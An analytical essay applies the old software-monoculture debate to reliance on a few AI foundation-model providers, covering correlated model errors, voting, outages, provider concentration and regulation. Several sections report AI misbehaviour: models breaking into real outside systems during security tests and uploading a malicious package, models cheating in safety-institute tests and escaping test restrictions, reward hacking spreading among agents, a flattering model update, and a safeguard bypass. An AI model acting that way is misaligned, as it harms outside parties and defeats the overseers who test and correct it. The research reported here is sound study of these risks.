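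The Brussels think tank CEPS (2024) urged governments and companies to consider diversifying their software, but thought the European Union's existing cybersecurity laws were enough if governments applied them properly.

Andrew Plato, who runs a security company, disputed the whole argument in *Software Monocultures*. He called outages a normal part of computing and pointed out that most organisations had recovered within hours. He added that modern computing depends on many other shared standards, from electrical power to encryption, which nobody proposes to break up. His most original point was that uniformity helps with detection, because a computer that starts downloading scripts from a suspicious website stands out among thousands running the same software.

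CERIAS had made the opposite claim in 2007, listing better detection of attacks among the benefits of diversity. Both claims can be right. A single infected machine is easier to spot among identical neighbours, but if an attack changes every machine in the same way, none of them stands out. In a mixed network, the same attack may cause visible errors on some machines and so alert the staff. Plato's argument therefore works best early in an attack, or against an intruder who takes over only a few machines.

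### Sending updates in stages

CrowdStrike now releases its threat updates in stages and lets customers decide when to take them. Jason Arbon, who runs a software-testing company, had recommended staged release in a ProMarket article. If CrowdStrike had sent the faulty update to 1 percent of the affected machines first and waited 78 minutes, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. But if the update had been sound, the other 99 percent would have waited 78 minutes for protection. That delay matters little for most updates, though the Slammer worm spread in only ten minutes.

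Staged release is a temporary form of diversity. For a few hours some machines run the new version and others run the old one, so a mistake in the new version cannot stop them all. This costs much less than a second operating system because staff still have only one system to learn. But it protects only against faults that appear quickly. If an attacker hides a back door in an update and waits, as the NotPetya attackers did with M.E.Doc, every stage may look normal.

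In November 2024 Microsoft also announced a tool that repairs Windows computers remotely when they cannot start, which would have saved much of the manual work that July. In 2025 it began testing a way for security products to run outside the core of Windows, where an error is less likely to crash the whole machine. Both changes reduce the damage that one supplier's mistake can do, without making Windows less common.

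### One key to many mailboxes

When a company rents email from Microsoft instead of running its own server, Microsoft can fix a flaw for every customer without waiting for anyone to install a patch. Providers of AI models can change their hosted models in the same way. Patch delay nearly disappears, but customers then depend on the security of a single provider.

In May and June 2023 a hacking group linked to China read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador in Beijing. The hackers took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. They had obtained a digital key that Microsoft used to sign the tokens that prove a user has logged in, so they could forge these tokens. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a flaw in its systems let the forged tokens open company and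 government accounts too.

In April 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and outside experts, concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer signing keys in 2021, after a replacement caused a major outage, and had no alert for keys that were too old. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, partly because it paid extra for detailed activity records that many other customers lacked. Microsoft never established how the group got the key.

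Here the repair was fast and uniform. Once Microsoft understood the problem, it disabled the key and shut the intruders out of every account. But the exposure was uniform too, because an agency that read its Microsoft email on Macs or Linux machines was no safer than one that used Windows. A 50 percent limit on operating systems would not have helped. Microsoft had stopped changing its keys for much the same reason that some users in 2003 were afraid to patch, and a provider that serves everyone has a strong reason to avoid maintenance that might cut off all its customers.

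In June 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a US House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every problem the board had identified. Microsoft promised to put security ahead of new features and to link executives' pay to security.

### Patching speeds now

Organisations patch far more than they did in 2003, but attackers are also faster. VPN Central's *One billion KEV records show patching teams are working harder* describes a recent Qualys study of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Qualys examined 52 of these flaws closely and found that organisations fixed 88 percent of them more slowly than attackers exploited them. For about half of the 52, attackers had a working exploit before any patch existed. Fast patching shortens such attacks but cannot prevent them, which supports Geer's emphasis on secret flaws.

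According to the technology site Random Chaos, the study also found that security teams closed 6.5 times as many repair requests as in 2022, yet the share of critical flaws still open after seven days rose from 56 to 63 percent. If patching followed a half-life curve, its half-life would have lengthened from about 8 days to about 10.5. That is still much shorter than the 30 days of 2003, although the studies covered different kinds of flaw.

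The same study found a median repair time of less than 14 days for endpoints, such as laptops and desktop computers, and 232 days for infrastructure. This fits the case for uniformity, because desktops are usually more alike than infrastructure and easier to manage from one place. But they are also easier to switch off for an hour, so the gap doesn't show how much uniformity contributes. The operators of critical systems, a concern of the 2003 report, still seem to patch slowly.

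Complaints about reliance on Microsoft have continued in Congress. In September 2025 Senator Ron Wyden asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the company for what he called gross cybersecurity negligence. His main example was a 2024 ransomware attack on Ascension, a large American hospital group, which exposed the data of 5.6 million people. The attackers exploited RC4, an encryption method from the 1980s that Windows still accepted by default. Customers could turn it off, but Wyden argued that most organisations keep Microsoft's default settings.

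Microsoft replied that it discouraged using RC4, but that disabling it completely would break many customers' systems. In December 2025 it announced that it would turn RC4 off by default by the middle of 2026. Changing one default can protect more organisations than years of warnings to individual administrators, and no collection of small suppliers could do it so quickly. But until Microsoft made the change, everyone who had kept the default had the same weakness.

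## Do different foundation models fail in the same way?

A hospital, a bank and a school can buy AI products from three companies and still depend on one foundation model. These models are so expensive to train that most companies rent access to someone else's, or download one and adapt it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that products in healthcare, finance and education now rely on a small number of models, so a fault in one model can affect all three sectors. Switching to another model protects a buyer only if that model has different faults.

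### What products inherit from a model

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" and called the growing reliance on a few such models homogenization. Other developers adapt a foundation model to their own task, for example by training it further. In 2021, almost all the best language-processing systems were adapted from a handful of models such as BERT, which Google also used in its search engine.

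Adapted models can inherit the original's defects, most of which are flaws such as learned errors, biases and weaknesses to certain inputs rather than programming mistakes. Image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, learned the error of often treating green grass as a sign of a cow. BERT had a bias towards judging similarity from an English-speaking point of view. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text, had a weakness to written words, and identified an apple as an iPod when the apple had a label reading "iPod".

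Blaster exploited a flaw in one Windows service, and Microsoft could replace the faulty code. An error that a model has learned usually isn't confined to one part of the model, and it may appear only some of the time. Researchers therefore give two models the same tasks and count how often both fail, whereas Garcia and colleagues could look up shared software flaws in a database.

Bommasani and colleagues expected foundation models to play a similar role in security to operating systems. A widely used model could be a single point of failure, but it could also be a "choke point" where one well-funded developer protects every product built on the model. In the debate over Windows, Geer had stressed the risk of a single point of failure, while Microsoft's defenders had stressed the benefit of central protection.

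### Monoculture without an attack

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan gave the first formal account of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They called the comparison with farming a mainstay of the computer security literature and cited Birman and Schneider's 2009 article, although that article disputed the usual view of monocultures. Bommasani and colleagues cited Kleinberg and Raghavan, but neither the 2003 report nor Birman and Schneider, so the idea reached AI research largely without the objections that Geer's critics had raised. A later study of shared weaknesses in AI models, *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026), cites the 2003 report.

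Kleinberg and Raghavan imagined two firms that each want to hire one person and choose in random order. Each can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the algorithm's second choice. If they rank candidates separately, the second firm can often hire its own first choice, which is based on an independent evaluation. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under certain conditions, each firm does best by using the algorithm, but both would hire better people on average if neither did.

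This harm doesn't require an attacker or a sudden failure, but it may be small. The firms did about 4 percent worse in one example with three candidates, and about 0.2 percent worse in another with three firms. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest possible loss in a related hiring model and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that a shared system could combine several algorithms and match or beat the results of firms that each used a different one. This resembles the argument for one operating system with automatic variation. The benefit of combining algorithms depends on their making different mistakes.

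### How often models give the same wrong answer

Suppose two models both get a four-option question wrong. If each picks one of the three wrong options at random, they will pick the same one a third of the time.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared real models with this baseline, using answers from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60 percent of the time on average. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two of these models were both wrong, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5 percent of pairs on Helm agreed on wrong answers more often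 than expected by chance.

The baseline assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true. If one wrong option attracts 70 percent of mistaken answers and the other two attract 15 percent each, two independent models will agree 53.5 percent of the time when both are wrong (0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15²). That is close to the 60 percent on Helm. Knight and Leveson had offered a similar explanation for their students' shared programming errors.

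*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes this objection more general, finding that the estimated amount of monoculture can fall to almost nothing when researchers change the baseline or the set of models and questions. The 60 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that developers build their models too much alike. It is better evidence about the risk of relying on those models, because a user who gets the same wrong answer from two models is misled whether the models' similarity or the question itself caused them to agree.

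The figure also leaves out how often both models are wrong in the first place. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that takes this into account. In a simplified form that uses only each model's chosen answer, it is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two independent models that are each right on 90 percent of four-option questions should give the same answer 81.3 percent of the time. They should both be right on 81 percent of the questions (0.9 × 0.9) and share a wrong answer on another 0.3 percent (0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 3). If they agree on 90 percent instead, κ is about 0.46, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance and 1 means the models always agree. The full version of κ also uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

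Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. But their measure assumes that a model that errs is equally likely to choose any of the wrong options, so hard questions could explain part of the trend. More capable models get fewer easy questions wrong, and the hard ones they still miss may have the most convincing wrong options. Errors in the answer key would have a similar effect, because capable models would agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong.

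### What makes models alike

Kim and colleagues also found that, on Hugging Face, models agreed on wrong answers more often if they had the same developer (by about 7 percentage points) or the same basic architecture (by about 8). On Helm, having the same developer added only 2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. In their regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer to about 60 percent of the questions both got wrong. This rose to about 74 percent if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Buying the best model from each of two companies may therefore provide less variety than buying a good model and a mediocre one, although few buyers would want the mediocre one.

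Training data is another likely cause. Developers use much of the same public text, and some train models on the output of other models. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that both practices could make failures more alike. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture* focuses on distillation, in which developers train a "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Many downloadable models learn from the answers of a few leading ones and may pick up their teachers' weaknesses.

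Buyers cannot always see such connections. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 22 percent of all questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of those. Such close agreement would be very surprising if the models were unrelated, but Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A hidden link would resemble the code that Geer believed many makers of network equipment had unknowingly shared. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting providers may overstate how varied a group of models is.

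Some inputs that defeat one model's safeguards also defeat those of other models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research in which inputs designed to fool one model fooled others more often when the models had a similar structure. An attacker who finds such an input against a model that anyone can download may be able to use it on a product whose inner workings are secret. By contrast, an attacker with an exploit for Windows would usually need a second one for Linux.

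### How much a second opinion helps

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) used 15 models to test the common suggestion of asking several models and taking the majority answer. On average, 87 percent of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. The majority answer was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

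The vote did worse than the best model partly because weaker models could outvote it, but shared errors also removed most of the benefit of voting. If 15 models had each been right only 80 percent of the time, and their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right on more than 99 percent of the questions.

Yet all 15 models failed together on only 1.6 percent of the questions. If every law firm in Colombia used a different model, an error that affected them all would be rare. A single firm that consulted all 15 would still have to work out which answer to trust. Variety among models therefore protects a society against total failure better than it helps one user find the right answer. Cowan had also drawn this distinction for software.

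Combining AI-written programs gives a similar partial benefit, as Ron and colleagues found. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes a larger study by Nogueira and colleagues, in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs gave less than half the improvement that independent errors would have allowed.

Shared errors also weaken checks in which one model grades another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67 percent for one of Meta's Llama models. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model had done better, with 51 percent against 41. Kim and colleagues found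 that a judge also tends to approve answers that contain the same mistakes it makes, so it overrates models that are less accurate than itself.

In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, each of up to 20 firms chose a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 percent (0.75²⁰) would have got none. The models' shared errors explain only part of the 20 percent, because sensible employers deciding independently would also reject applicants who suit the job badly.

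### Break-ins and cheating during tests

Multiple-choice questions reveal little about how models behave when they act on their own. In 2026, models from several companies broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), explains that testers had told the Claude models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the Internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems were real. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

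*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, a CNN story from August 2026, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) describe break-ins by other developers' models. The companies trained their models separately, so the incidents might suggest a shared flaw, but they may also reflect a shared testing practice. If a developer tells a capable model to attack a network and the barrier meant to contain it fails, the result can be a real break-in. Anthropic found fault with both the test's configuration and the models' recklessness, which supports both explanations. The incidents alone do not show whether the models are equally prone to this behaviour, because the number of break-ins also depends on how many tests each company ran.

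The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models more systematically by counting how often they cheated in its security tests, by breaking the rules or going outside the task. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports the results of 475 runs of each model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 percent, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1 percent. At this sample size, a gap of two or three points could easily be chance.

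These models cheated at similar rates but in different ways. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems and searched the Internet for answers, while Claude models got around the restrictions on their test environment. AISI attributed much of the behaviour to how developers had trained the models, not just to how capable they were. The models did share a weakness in that they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time when AISI asked them about it.

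However, models can fail at similar rates without failing in the same situations. If Claude Opus 4.7 cheated only in situations where GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated, both would cheat 9.1 percent of the time. If their cheating were independent, both would cheat about 1.1 percent of the time (0.126 × 0.091). AISI's rates are compatible with either possibility. But the rate at which two models both cheat cannot exceed the lower of their individual rates, so pairing either model with one that cheated in 1 percent of runs would keep joint cheating to 1 percent at most.

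### Does cheating spread like a worm?

AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little human direction) can influence one another when they work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the test and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Of the agents working alone, all running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7 percent cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94 percent cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat.

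Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, 64 others always submitted honest code, and the remaining 191 were free to do either. When the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of free agents that cheated on the first of two problems rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds. Across the networks, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for agents without one.

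This resembles a cascade, since one agent's cheating made its neighbours more likely to cheat. But the planted cheater cannot have started most of it, because it had only six neighbours and about 21 of the 191 agents (11 percent) cheated. Seeing honest teammates fail may also have led agents to cheat. In another of Vaid's experiments, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. The outbreak therefore probably had many starting points, whereas a worm can spread from a single machine. It also depended on the task, since no free agent cheated on the second problem.

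Detecting the cheats gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer running the same model as the cheaters approved 1 of 172 cheats, so agents that share a model do not always fail in the same way. Even so, 34 percent of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too.

Every free agent in the large networks ran gpt-5.6-luna, so Vaid did not test whether a mixture of models would slow the spread. Experiments with other models suggest the choice of models would matter. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But every OpenAI model Vaid tested was more likely to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat, as were two smaller models that anyone can download, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. A cheat in a shared record, unlike an exploit for one operating system, is readable code that many models can imitate. Mixing models that all tend to copy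 would probably do little to slow the spread.

Cheating spread even though a quarter of the agents in each network were planted agents that never cheated. Such agents might slow the spread, as immune people slow a disease, but they may also have encouraged some cheating, because their neighbours could see honest code failing the test. They did more good when they posted warnings about the faulty test, which kept cheating to 12 percent after three rounds instead of 30. The way agents communicate may therefore matter as much as which models they run.

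It is also hard to predict which models will resist. In a study by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

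## One model provider or several?

In 2003, Windows had more than 90 percent of the desktop market by every count. No foundation model has such a share, and surveys differ on which company leads. But a few companies supply most of the models that businesses pay for, so those businesses have to decide whether to rely on one well-run supplier or spread the risk among several.

### How concentrated model use is

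According to *2026* (2026), the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures' report on business spending, Anthropic received 55 percent of what companies spent on APIs, the connections through which their own programs use a hosted model. OpenAI received 31 percent and Google 9 percent. A year earlier, the shares were 40, 27 and 21 percent. *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, an earlier survey by the venture capital firm a16z, put OpenAI first with about 56 percent of spending.

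Each firm has invested in the company it ranked first, Menlo in Anthropic and a16z in OpenAI, as The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* points out. The rankings may also differ because of timing and the choice of respondents, since a16z polled only 100 executives, all at very large companies. The surveys agree more closely on how concentrated spending is. Menlo's top three companies took 95 percent of spending, and the executives a16z polled expected the same three to take 89 percent in 2026.

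Many customers already pay more than one provider. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses payment records from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. In October 2026, 44.8 percent of the businesses in its sample paid Anthropic, 40.6 percent paid OpenAI, and 56.8 percent paid for at least one AI product. So at least 28.6 percent paid both Anthropic and OpenAI (44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8), or about half of those that paid for AI. The sample covers more than 85,000 American businesses, and one payment in a month is enough to count, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026).

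SaaStr's *Who's Winning Enterprise AI Now* describes a survey of about 500 respondents that supports the same conclusion. By March 2026, 56 percent of companies used OpenAI's models, 48 percent Anthropic's and 40 percent Google's, so at least 22 percent used two or more. But a company may use one provider's model to write code and another's to answer customers, so that each task still depends on a single model. Payment records do not show whether companies divide tasks this way.

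Shares of spending also mostly reflect a few heavy users. According to Kharazian, 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and most of those businesses are in technology, finance and technical services. Downloaded models hardly appear in the spending figures, because a company can run one without paying its developer. Menlo found that open-source models accounted for 4 percent of spending but 19 percent of use.

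### A correction that reaches everybody

The best argument for relying on a few well-run providers is that a company hosting a model can fix it for every customer at once. Microsoft can do this with the email it hosts, but could not do it with Windows in 2003.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to act rashly. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. By comparison, in 2003 it took about 30 days to patch half of the systems vulnerable to a critical flaw.

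The flattering version had reached a service with hundreds of millions of users just as easily, because OpenAI's tests had not stopped it. But OpenAI could undo its mistake centrally, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had to repair their computers by hand.

The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, can publish a corrected version, but people who run old copies have to replace them, much as Windows users had to install patches. The advantage is that a downloaded copy stays the same until its user replaces it, and nobody else can switch it off.

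### Two days when access stopped

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Stan (2026) reported in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the models had been available for three days.

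Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. After watching a demonstration, the company said the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them too. Siddiqui (2026), in *US government forces Anthropic to pull its advanced AI models*, named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as one of the models Anthropic meant. The government's letter gave no details, so outsiders had only Anthropic's account of how serious the problem was.

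Customers could get through the cut-off without a second provider because Anthropic's other models kept working. A second American provider would also have helped, though the same government could have sent it a similar order. Kharazian lists Fable among the leading models that businesses were paying for in October, so the cut-off was not permanent.

The order also shows how quickly a government can withdraw a hosted model. If the flaw had been as dangerous as officials apparently feared, shutting down one company's service would have protected people everywhere within hours. An order could not have done that for a model people had already downloaded.

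On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the same morning. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, wrote that outages were common but it was unusual for all three to go down together. Tiwari (2026), in *Global AI Blackout*, reported that users in the United States made more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT alone.

Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the companies' explanations. OpenAI blamed a routing error that began at about 7:43 am Pacific time and lasted 34 minutes, and it later recorded a second period of errors. Anthropic blamed an unspecified infrastructure problem, which ended by 9:16. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, and some of its services were down for about three and a half hours.

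SpaceXAI also apologised to its "impacted compute partners", meaning companies that use its computers. Anthropic may have been one of them. In June, Constantin (2026) had reported in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that Anthropic was renting a data centre from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. That would explain why Claude and Grok failed together, but nobody has confirmed it, and it would not explain OpenAI's routing error. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the overlap was a coincidence or the result of a hidden dependency.

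Complaints about Google's Gemini models also rose that morning, but Google never reported an outage, as Schoon (2026) noted in *It's not just you; ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down*. A company with Gemini as its backup would probably have kept working. One that used Claude as a backup for Grok might have found that both relied on the same company's data centers.

### One provider, a fallback, or two at once

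Suppose a firm uses a hosted model to answer customers' questions. It could rely on one provider, keep a second as a fallback, or send every question to two providers and have an employee settle any disagreement.

ChatGPT's record gives a plausible failure rate for a single provider. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?*, a tracker that relies on users' complaints, counted 22 incidents and about 22.5 hours of downtime in the twelve months to 3 September 2026, or 0.26 percent of the year. If a second provider had the same downtime but failed independently, both would be down at once for about three and a half minutes a year (0.00257² × 8,760 hours). The firm would also lose 110 minutes over 22 incidents if it took five minutes to notice each one and switch.

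Suppose also that each provider has a 1 percent chance per year of a break-in that exposes everything its customers have sent it, and that each model gets 10 percent of questions wrong. Both figures are invented.

| Arrangement | Hours without service per year | Chance that thieves get most of the firm's data | Wrong answers that nobody notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 22.5 | 1% | 10% |
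| One provider with a fallback | 1.9 | 1% | 10% |
| Two providers, answers compared | 45 | 2% | 0.6% to 3% |

The fallback removes more than 90 percent of the downtime but does not improve the answers. It hardly increases the risk of theft, because thieves who broke into the second provider would find only the questions that arrived during an outage, about one in 400.

Comparing answers from two providers nearly doubles the risk of theft, because both hold all the data. It also doubles the downtime if the firm needs both answers, since a failure at either provider stops the work. The firm could accept a single answer during outages, but it would then have no second answer to check it against.

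The comparison catches more errors when the two models make different mistakes, and it would catch none if they always made the same ones. If the models err independently, both are wrong on 1 percent of questions. When both were wrong, models on the Helm leaderboard chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. At that rate, the firm would miss errors on 0.6 percent of questions. If the second model instead fails on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, both are wrong on 5 percent, and the firm would miss errors on 3 percent. In either case, staff would have to settle between 12 and 18 percent of the questions.

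The estimate for the fallback assumes that the two providers fail independently, which the September outage gives some reason to doubt. If Claude was down throughout the first 34 minutes of OpenAI's outage, a firm that used one as a fallback for the other was without service that morning for about ten times as long as the estimate predicts for a whole year. A smaller model running on the firm's own computers might be a safer fallback than a better model in another company's data centre. Whichever fallback it chooses, the firm has to test it regularly, because instructions written for one model may work badly with another.

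### Chinese models and the House report

Many of the cheapest good models that a firm can run on its own computers are Chinese. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026), chaired by Republicans Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on this trend. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives the report's title as "Beijing's AI Playbook". The chairs compared these models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove such equipment.

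IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises what the three American companies covered by the investigation told the committees. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One of them powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This became public only when an outside developer recognised the Moonshot model.

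The Composer case matters most to anyone trying to avoid a monoculture. People can download a model, adapt it and rename it, so a buyer might choose products from two American companies without knowing that both use the same Chinese model. If somebody found a flaw in the original model, nobody would have a list of the products to fix. The chairs proposed an "AI bill of materials", which would tell buyers which models a product contains. This would be useful whatever country the models came from.

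The comparison with Huawei is less convincing. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model built into a larger system, but said it could give up most of its other uses almost immediately. That is far less work than replacing equipment on cell towers across the country. Airbnb and DoorDash had also paid the Chinese developers nothing, so the developers had no contract to cancel.

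The chairs also warned that licence terms were changing. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. But IANS points out that a company that already has a copy of a model can keep running it. The company would miss later versions, including corrections, but it would not lose access overnight the way Anthropic's customers did in June.

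The chairs were also concerned that attackers use these models. They described break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The danger is serious, but stopping American companies from using Chinese models would not reduce it, because attackers could still download them.

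Citing federal investigations, the chairs accused major Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. If true, this also weakens the case for using Chinese models to add variety, because a model trained on another's answers may learn its mistakes. A Chinese model would then be a poor check on an American model's answers, though still a good fallback during an outage.

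The report made 12 recommendations, according to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). One would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and another would build up American open-weight models. The ban would reduce the number of suppliers immediately, while new American models would take time to arrive. The committees concluded that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance businesses wanted. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who called the inquiry political and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The newspaper has an obvious interest in the matter, but the committees' own finding suggests that the experts are right about costs.

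People who distrust a supplier may have good reasons to exclude it, such as hidden behaviour that ordinary tests miss. But they should weigh those reasons against the loss of variety. A hospital that can choose only among three American providers is safer from Chinese interference but more exposed to a fault, or a government order, that affects all three.

### The 2003 remedies applied to AI

#### A cap on market share

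If the 2003 report's 50 percent limit applied to spending on models, Anthropic would exceed it by Menlo's figures, and OpenAI would exceed it by a16z's. A regulator would have to choose what to count. Spending leaves out most downloaded models, and counting brands would miss products such as Composer 2. Shares also change quickly, so a limit might force customers to leave a provider that was about to lose its lead anyway. By Menlo's count, Google lost more than half of its share in a year.

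Financial regulators have come closest to this idea, though they have not set a cap. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the regulators of the largest economies, named reliance on a few AI suppliers as a danger to the financial system. It also warned that banks using similar models might trade in similar ways and make market swings worse. A second supplier would prevent this only if its models behaved differently.

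The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025. It requires banks to assess how much they depend on any one technology supplier and to plan how they would leave suppliers that support critical functions. It also lets European supervisors oversee the most important suppliers directly. In November 2025 the supervisors named 19 such suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops foundation models.

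If a hundred banks use the same model and their exit plans all name the same fallback provider, each plan looks sound on its own, but that provider may not have enough computing capacity if all the banks switch at once. Only someone who can see all the plans can notice this problem, which is a good reason for regulators to collect them.

#### Interchangeable interfaces

The 2003 report's call for open interfaces is easier to meet with models than with Windows in one respect, because most models accept and return ordinary text. Services such as OpenRouter give developers access to hundreds of models through one platform. The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to remove obstacles to switching.

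A law that standardises how programs send questions to models cannot make two models respond in the same way. DoorDash's estimate of six months to replace one model shows this limit. A common gateway can also add a shared weakness, since its failure cuts off every model behind it.

#### Government purchasing

Governments could spread their contracts among several providers and require each to name the models it uses. American proposals in 2026 focused more on which country models come from. Besides the House chairs' recommendations, Congress was considering a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

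Support for American open-weight models would increase choice if it produced models that businesses wanted. The House Select Committee on China's press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), describes the problem as a choice between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. A good American model that anyone could download would satisfy both those who want a trusted supplier and those who want more variety. But the rule about federal contracts concerns only nationality, so an agency could obey it while running everything on one American model. Geer's later doubts about the power of government purchasing apply here too.

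#### Liability

The European Union has adopted a limited form of the liability that the 2003 report called for. Its Product Liability Directive of 2024, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. If a defect injures people, damages their property or destroys their data, they can claim compensation from the software's maker without proving negligence. Businesses cannot use the directive to recover income they lose when a provider is down.

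Open-weight models make it harder to decide who should pay for harm. The directive exempts free and open-source software that its maker supplies outside a commercial activity, so a company that builds such a model into a product may be the only one a victim can sue. That gives the company a reason to test the model carefully, though it did not train the model and may not be able to fix it.

Another old objection is that liability could leave customers with fewer providers, because large companies survive lawsuits best. Insurance would only partly protect smaller providers. Insurers can cover many independent losses because few of them happen in the same year, but a flaw in a widely used model could bring thousands of claims at once.
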